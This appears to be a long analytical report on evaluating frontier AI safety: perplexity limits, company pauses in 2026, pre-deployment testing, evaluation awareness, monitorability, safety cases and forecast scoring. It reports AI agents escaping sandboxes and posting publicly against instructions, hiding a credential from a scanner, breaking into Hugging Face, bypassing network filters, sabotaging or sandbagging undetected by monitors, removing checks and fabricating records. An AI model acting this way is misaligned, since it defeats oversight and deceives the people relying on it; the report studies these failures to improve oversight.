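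That argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and less careful. But every developer can use it, and if each one pauses only when it has a significant lead, nobody pauses in a close race, however alarming the test results are. SaferAI's researchers had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

Amodei answered Calvin's list with examples of costly restraint, including Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos. These examples are evidence of how the company behaves. But outsiders can't plan around a voluntary delay, because they can't know in advance whether the company will choose to do it again.

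### A common limit on perplexity

When one developer pauses alone, its competitors can carry on. A limit that all of them accept could address this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit when OpenAI published its log-perplexity data in November 2026. Developers would agree on a capability level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit to staying below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then set the next limit in the same way.

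The limit would set how low the figure may go. Pachocki didn't say exactly where the first limit should be, but he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He thinks AI-designed improvements in pretraining could bring these capabilities closer as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that range, and to have people try to break the safety arguments for those models, by the time anyone first uses one.

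Pachocki's example of a monitoring milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the reasoning an AI system writes before it answers and looks for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects the main current safety checks to get less reliable as perplexity falls, and he expects models to get better at recognising tests.

Under this proposal, a developer can stop a run before the model reaches the limit and before any staff use it, because it can calculate log-perplexity at intervals during pretraining. It also doesn't have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, the step that made Anthropic's threshold so hard to interpret.

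A limit would still need an early warning. Log-perplexity has been falling in roughly straight lines, so the lead time is the remaining distance to the limit divided by the rate of decline. A warning at 0.72 for a limit of 0.70 would have given 11 months' notice at the rate METR found up to February 2026, but about 47 days at the rate since then.

Pachocki acknowledges that companies train on different data and evaluate on different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The Hindustan Times also asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept the limit. The condition for lifting the limit is much vaguer than the limit itself. Unless the developers agree on a test that a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring must pass, each can declare its own monitoring good enough.

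The most discussed objection is that models can improve without any change in perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on 30 November, tried to measure by how much. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from two things, the log-perplexity of its base model and its release date:

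```
index score = constant + a × log-perplexity + b × release date
```

The coefficient b, the yearly gain for models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models, whose perplexity was also improving, gained 13.3 points a year, so b was 52% of their gain (interval 35% to 75%). If the result holds for other models, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A gain of ten index points would then take about 17 months instead of nine.

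Ivanov adjusted for the different ways models split text into tokens, and used only text from after the models' training data ended. The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or miscellaneous text. This somewhat supports OpenAI's choice to test on its own code, though he found this only in open-weight models.

He is unsure whether the 52% applies to the leading closed models. Under a limit, companies would also move researchers and computing power from pretraining to the methods still allowed, which could make models at fixed perplexity improve faster than they do now. But those methods may depend on better base models and yield smaller and smaller gains without them.

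Ivanov's sample also leaves out the largest known gain of this kind, the 22 index points between GPT-4o and o3. Most of that gain came from the invention of reasoning models, and all 19 models in his sample are reasoning models. A limit on perplexity would have done almost nothing to slow that advance, and it wouldn't slow a similar one.

Companies could also cheat by artificially raising a model's perplexity. Ivanov's deliberately silly example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on text containing that letter, because it assigns such text zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable. Less obvious tricks might keep a strong model on the permitted side of the limit.

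The limit is still useful because, as Ivanov says, halving the pace is better than nothing and may even be the right amount. But the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to include a limit on finished models, or much of the progress would continue outside the agreement.

### What stopped work in the summer of 2026

Seven decisions to pause work or withhold a model became public between July and September 2026. They give some idea of whether thresholds change what companies do.

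| Made public | Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stronger controls | Threshold set in advance |
| 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks, and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Incident and threshold |
| 31 August | Anthropic halts external hacking evaluations and pauses its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Probably an incident |
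| 1 September | OpenAI limits Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers | Threshold set in advance |
| 15 September | Meta's delay of a Muse model | "Safety and security concerns", not specified |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test before release |

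Only two of the seven decisions clearly followed from a threshold set in advance, and both concern the same model and threshold. Reuters reported the first in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026), and Axios reported the second in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

The two-week pause is harder to classify. Gonzales connected it with Astra's approach to the threshold, but it also came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Axios described the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether either cause alone would have led to the pause.

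Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The trigger in the table is an inference from the timing. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

The broadest pause, in late September, also followed an incident. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent in training had got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when that condition is met, a weakness it shares with many of the thresholds SaferAI rated.

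GPT-6.1 Astra is the one clear case of a test stopping a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The report doesn't mention a reliability threshold set beforehand, and OpenAI may have just judged that the result was bad enough. The decision looks sensible, but a company under more commercial pressure could have released the model despite the same result.

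Seven decisions don't show that incidents matter more than thresholds. When a threshold works as intended, the developer has its safeguards ready by the time the capability arrives, so there is no pause to report. Still, only incidents revealed that some training and test environments were unsafe. Most frameworks at the time set thresholds for what a model could do but included much less about how securely the company ran it.

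To find out whether a threshold changed a decision, an assessor has to know what the company would otherwise have done. For example, OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities when the model reached a threshold, but began releasing it two days later. The threshold affected who got which abilities, but it delayed the release only if OpenAI had planned, before the tests, to release the model sooner. A developer could make this easy to check by giving an outside assessor its dated plans for release and safeguards before each round of testing. If a model then crosses a threshold and the plans don't change, either the developer had prepared for that result or the threshold had no effect, and the earlier plans would usually show which.

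## Checking that models are tested before use and that the tests still work

A threshold can change a decision only if someone tests the model beforehand and the test still works. An assessor can check the timing mostly from a list of dates. Checking the tests is harder, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and their written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of how they behave.

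### Six facts about one model

An assessor can start with six facts about a model. The table gives them for GPT-6 Astra, mostly from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which the company published the day it began releasing the model.

| What to find out | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| When testing began | Unclear; the results that raised the alarm came in early August 2026 |
| When internal deployment began | Unclear; internal work with the model was under way by 7 August |
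| When the system card appeared | 3 September, the day release began |
| Who tested | OpenAI, and outsiders who tried to get past the safeguards |
| How long they had | Unclear |
| What the findings changed | Paused work, stricter isolation, wider monitoring, limits on who gets the full hacking abilities |

The missing dates matter because an outsider who knows only the test and release dates can't tell how long staff used a model before the safety results arrived. Suppose staff at a company start using a model on 1 March, the main safety results arrive on 15 May, and the company releases the model with a system card on 1 June. Customers get the model 17 days after the results, but staff used it for 75 days before anyone had them.

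A clean test result is more reassuring when the testers had more time. Three days may be enough to run a standard set of questions, but probably not to find an unusual way around the safeguards. Governments can help give testers more time. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow for capability assessments, and released it to the public on 9 July. The partners already had the model before the public release, so this check came before wide use but not before all use.

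The last row is the best evidence that the tests had some effect. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Tests had even more effect on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved that model partly because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

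### Why release is a late checkpoint

Developers may use a model for months before they release it, if they release it at all. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The company had built the model to work by itself for very long periods. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when staff began using the model, it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not picked up.

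Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on an entry for the NanoGPT speedrun contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its entry on the public site. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This did no obvious damage, but a model available only inside OpenAI had changed something outside the company, and OpenAI could not undo it.

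In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so a system that approves actions one at a time may miss their combined effect.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

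This was a sensible response, but the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should therefore start with limited, closely monitored use. That seems right, but this approach works only if the early failures are mild. Testing can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The first checkpoint therefore has to come before a model gets tools and a possible route to the internet, even just for testing.

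Company rules have been slow to reflect this. A governance framework OpenAI published in May 2026 applied its risk assessment to models deployed externally, and to internal deployment only "in some cases". By September, OpenAI required Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before internal use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It also says frontier training should take place without live internet access. If OpenAI published the dates of those reviews, outsiders could fill in most of the table above.

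### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a model's test behaviour unrepresentative, and it can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Take a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 2% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is:

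```
0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%
```

If its successor recognises 80% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 3.6%. The developer could honestly report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, although users would see no change.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of cases in which an OpenAI model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They also found that models were less likely to act covertly when they reasoned that they were being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that such evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from near zero to close to American levels in a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026),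 Neo Research found it in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. They found that the models behaved worse in tests, although the usual fear is that models behave better in them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures for a test of whether models respect warnings, which Hsu and Arnesen compared with anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

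Results seem to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the genuine warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot, in opposite directions. The experiment supports this explanation better than the guesses alone, but there were only six models and the match between test and real cases was approximate.

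A small experiment on another company's model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

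The two findings may be compatible. A line about measuring behaviour gives the model a strong hint about what the testers want, much as stating the right purpose did in OpenAI's experiment. If so, assessors can't apply one fixed correction to every test score, because the error can go in either direction and depends on what the model guesses the testers want. They would do better to run each test with several descriptions of its purpose and publish the range of scores. For models already in use, a developer can also compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and repeat the comparison for each new model.

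Tests need to be checked repeatedly because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warned on 3 December, a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and use, and with *adversarial auditing*, in which other AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. In November, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture such behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

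### When the reasoning reveals less

All these measurements of evaluation awareness are based on how often a model writes that it is being tested, so they miss a model that notices and doesn't write it down. *Monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, has started to fall.

In its safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the change a "substantial decrease". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers asked it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that the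 model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI stresses that the evasion happened mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. One piece of evidence for the second claim is a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's programming work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning may get fewer flags for the same behaviour. The monitors can also examine actions, so the drop is probably at least partly real. The evidence would be more convincing if OpenAI reported flags based on actions alone.

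Design choices can reduce monitorability. Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent, since other companies could extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Training can also reduce monitorability. OpenAI disclosed that automatic graders had accidentally scored the reasoning as well as the result in some reinforcement learning for recent models, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The company presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis.

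By 1 December, OpenAI had proposed monitorability as the first safety check for developers to share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify what a model would have to do to pass.

### How old the evidence is

A test can also be sound but out of date. The best example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which bears on the fear that it could help amateurs make biological weapons. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use the leading AI models of the time and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory, and the researchers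 had registered their analysis plan in advance.

Only roughly four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial found no large benefit, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

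By early December 2026, that evidence was 15 months old. One way to judge how much that matters is to convert the age into doublings:

```
growth since the study = 2^(age / doubling time)
```

At METR's doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon would have grown almost fourfold by the time the trial was published and about 36-fold by December. At the slower rate of 196 days, it would have grown about fivefold by December. These figures describe software tasks and don't measure how much more a new model would help in a laboratory, but they suggest that the trial tested models far behind the current ones.

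Evidence of danger usually stays valid longer than evidence of safety. If the trial had found that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal, newer models without safeguards would very probably help at least as much. But a finding that they helped little doesn't show that more capable models would also help little. Comparing old and new models on a biology benchmark takes days instead of months, but it can't replace a new trial, because benchmark scores were already high when the models gave novices so little help. A higher score would still be a good reason to repeat the trial.

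Assessors should therefore record which models a study used and when the study ended, as well as when it was published. Someone who saw only the publication date, February 2026, would think this trial was about six months newer than it is.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is meant to show how much a set of test results proves when taken together, which a list of the results leaves open. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) noted that AI developers could use them for decisions about internal deployment too.

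A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the model won't cause serious harm outside the company. Three smaller claims could support this: the model is unlikely to try to escape its sandbox, it would probably fail if it tried, and monitors would catch it if it succeeded. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as alignment tests for the first and attempts by security staff to break out of the sandbox for the second.

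Writing the argument down makes its weaknesses easier to see. Suppose the company estimates a 5% chance that the model tries to escape, a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 10% chance that monitors miss an escape. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance of an unnoticed escape. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding monitors. If the monitors would miss half of the successful escapes, the risk is 0.25%, five times as high. The 5% estimate also depends on alignment tests that the model may recognise as tests.

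On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the main rules:

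- Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

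The dissent report is probably the most useful of these, since people who have spent months preparing a run will struggle to find the flaw in their own argument. The vetoes are weaker than they look because everyone who holds one works for the company. The proposal also starts at reinforcement learning, after pretraining has given the model much of its knowledge. Mowshowitz thinks the rules might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. By 18 November the company said it had introduced safety cases. Outsiders will be able to judge these measures better once they can see a safety case that failed or a dissent report that changed a run.

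### Grading whole companies

People without time to examine each model may turn to a scorecard. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, still the latest in early December, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The "Risk assessment" column covers tests for dangerous abilities and the use of outside testers.

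| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

No company scored higher than D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems. The panel advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

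The broad groups in the table are believable, but the exact order is not very reliable. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. If the six areas count equally, a company's score would move by about 0.02 if one expert changed one grade by a full letter, more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Some indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, such as by answering its survey or endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which it organised. A company could test its models well without doing either.

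The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, Astra and OpenAI's safety cases. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

Grading the models' behaviour directly avoids that last problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the startup Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. In its test of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A difference that large is probably meaningful, but low scores are hard to interpret when models can recognise tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time on Gray Swan's test and about 30% on a benchmark that peralice helped to build.

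## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Test results describe existing models, so preparing for future ones requires forecasts. Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone can compare it with what happened. So far, skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, though not on every measure.

### What makes a forecast checkable

To serve as evidence of foresight, a forecast needs a date, a probability and a *resolution rule*, which states in advance what observation will settle the question. Without such a rule, a forecast like "AI will transform programming by 2028" can hardly be proved wrong. Some decision should also depend on the forecast. For example, a water utility might plan to replace its control software once the forecast chance of an AI-run attack within two years passes 20%.

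A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who says "30% chance of rain" every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

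The *Brier score* rewards forecasters for being informative as well as calibrated. For a forecast with probability p, it is:

```
Brier score = (p − o)²
```

Here o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong scores 1. If she believes the chance is q but reports p, she can expect a score of:

```
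q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²
```

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. So she does best by reporting what she believes.

In an informal poll, METR's staff gave a 68% chance to a time horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026. If that happens, the forecast scores (0.68 − 1)², or 0.10. If it doesn't, the score is 0.68², or 0.46.

It is hard to say which score the staff have earned. In May, METR put the time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which does not establish that it was above 16. METR also considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR has three figures that differ in how they count cheating, and the question resolves as no under one of them and yes under the other two. A usable resolution rule would have to specify, before anyone saw the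 results, how to treat lower bounds and cheating.

### Five ways of collecting forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes how the panel follows AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records, over three years. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can tell a change of mind from a change of participants. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts, which a median doesn't show, to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

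Some of LEAP's questions resolve by a vote of the panel, which makes them easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Together these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, so experts do not think it more likely than not by then.

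An earlier question asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. A forecaster who was sure that 30% would choose "rapid progress" would answer 30%, even if she thought it had no chance of winning the vote. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out that it had presented these predicted shares as probabilities.

On Metaculus, a public website, anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with people on 464 of the site's questions. The models' Brier scores appeared to be better than the crowd's but were well behind the experts'. The site's questions about general AI are still open, so observers can only track how the forecast dates change. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,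 an April 2026 review from RAND, a US research organisation, the estimated time to general AI had shrunk from 50 years to about five years from 2025, or around 2030, even for a version that requires robotic skills. By late July 2026, the site's date for the first general AI system had moved later, to October 2032. The robotics requirement may explain why the date moved later while models were beating expectations in mathematics and programming.

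AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. It asks for the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the four surveys: 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 2024 answer was 2098. The latest survey is large, with 1,580 usable responses, but only 10% of those invited responded, and staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented. AI Impacts published it in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

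In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see each other's reasoning in between, so they can change their minds without pressure from a senior colleague. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the survey of 272 experts on AI risks used three such rounds. A policy Delphi uses similar rounds to map disagreement instead of seeking a consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used one to study European AI policy. Of the 203 specialists invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. The researchers did not present the first round's results in full detail, and they admitted new people to the second round. Only 12 people answered both. Admitting new people may have brought in more points of view, but the design left participants little opportunity to revise their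 answers.

The participants rated how probable and how desirable various policies were, on scales from 1 to 5. Some of the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were among those they thought less likely. These ratings are useful for identifying preparations that specialists want but don't expect. But readers can't calculate a Brier score from them, because a rating of "likely" has neither a numerical probability nor a date.

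A scenario combines many forecasts into one story. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over its own development by 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, a development the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months.

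The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. They averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions, which they consider a worse method, gives 75%. Progress on coding time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they published, which contained an error. They disclosed all this and published their spreadsheet, so others can redo the grading. A critic should still judge them by the published curve, since that is the one readers could have used for planning.

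### The record so far

The forecasts below come from Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, the institute's reports on LEAP, and Todd's review in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Some of the forecasts have deadlines a few weeks away, but the outcomes are already fairly clear.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: best score on hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
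| LEAP experts: 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May |
| Todd: score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2025 survey: score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
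| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: a leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Experts probably underestimated progress in programming, but the test was too small to show by how much. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, or 33%, a score experts hadn't expected until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes this as evidence that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader noted that four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. If the 15 problems were a random sample, a 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate would run from about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is above the forecast.

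The time horizon forecast has a clearer flaw. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, when the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Its forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about 216 days, which is longer than METR's long-run figure of 196 days and much longer than the 89 days METR had published in January for models since 2024. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

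The final reading could still be close to 3.4 hours, because METR has had trouble measuring newer models. The experts would then score well because the measurement had failed, which is a reason to check why a forecast came true before crediting the forecasters.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. These are terrible scores, but they concern one question. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well over the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so knowing the subject apparently gave the specialists little advantage.

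AI's progress in mathematics has continued to surprise people. Todd reports that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though full validation could take years. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. If mathematicians accept the proof, that forecast will score a respectable 0.16, even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. Questions with distant deadlines should therefore also be asked with earlier deadlines. Otherwise, forecasters can be badly wrong about timing without any effect on their scores.

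Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores, by contrast, were too high, though flaws in the test may explain part of the shortfall. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had test cases that reject correct solutions. *AI 2027* also predicted faster growth in company valuations and faster overall progress than occurred. Its schedule was still closer to what happened than those of most experts.

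### Surprise as an indicator

An occasional surprise is normal. Suppose a ministry makes 20 forecasts of AI progress, each with a range it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result. About four results should fall outside their ranges, two because progress was faster than expected and two because it was slower. If progress is faster than the range allowed in eight cases, the ministry's plans almost certainly rest on a wrong picture of AI progress. If the ranges were sound and the errors independent, eight or more such misses would occur in only about one in 2,400 sets of 20 forecasts.

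Forecast errors are rarely independent. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming together, so several missed forecasts may have one cause. People also write more about surprises than about forecasts that came true. An organisation that wants to use surprise as an indicator should choose its questions in advance and count all of them, including those with unsurprising results.

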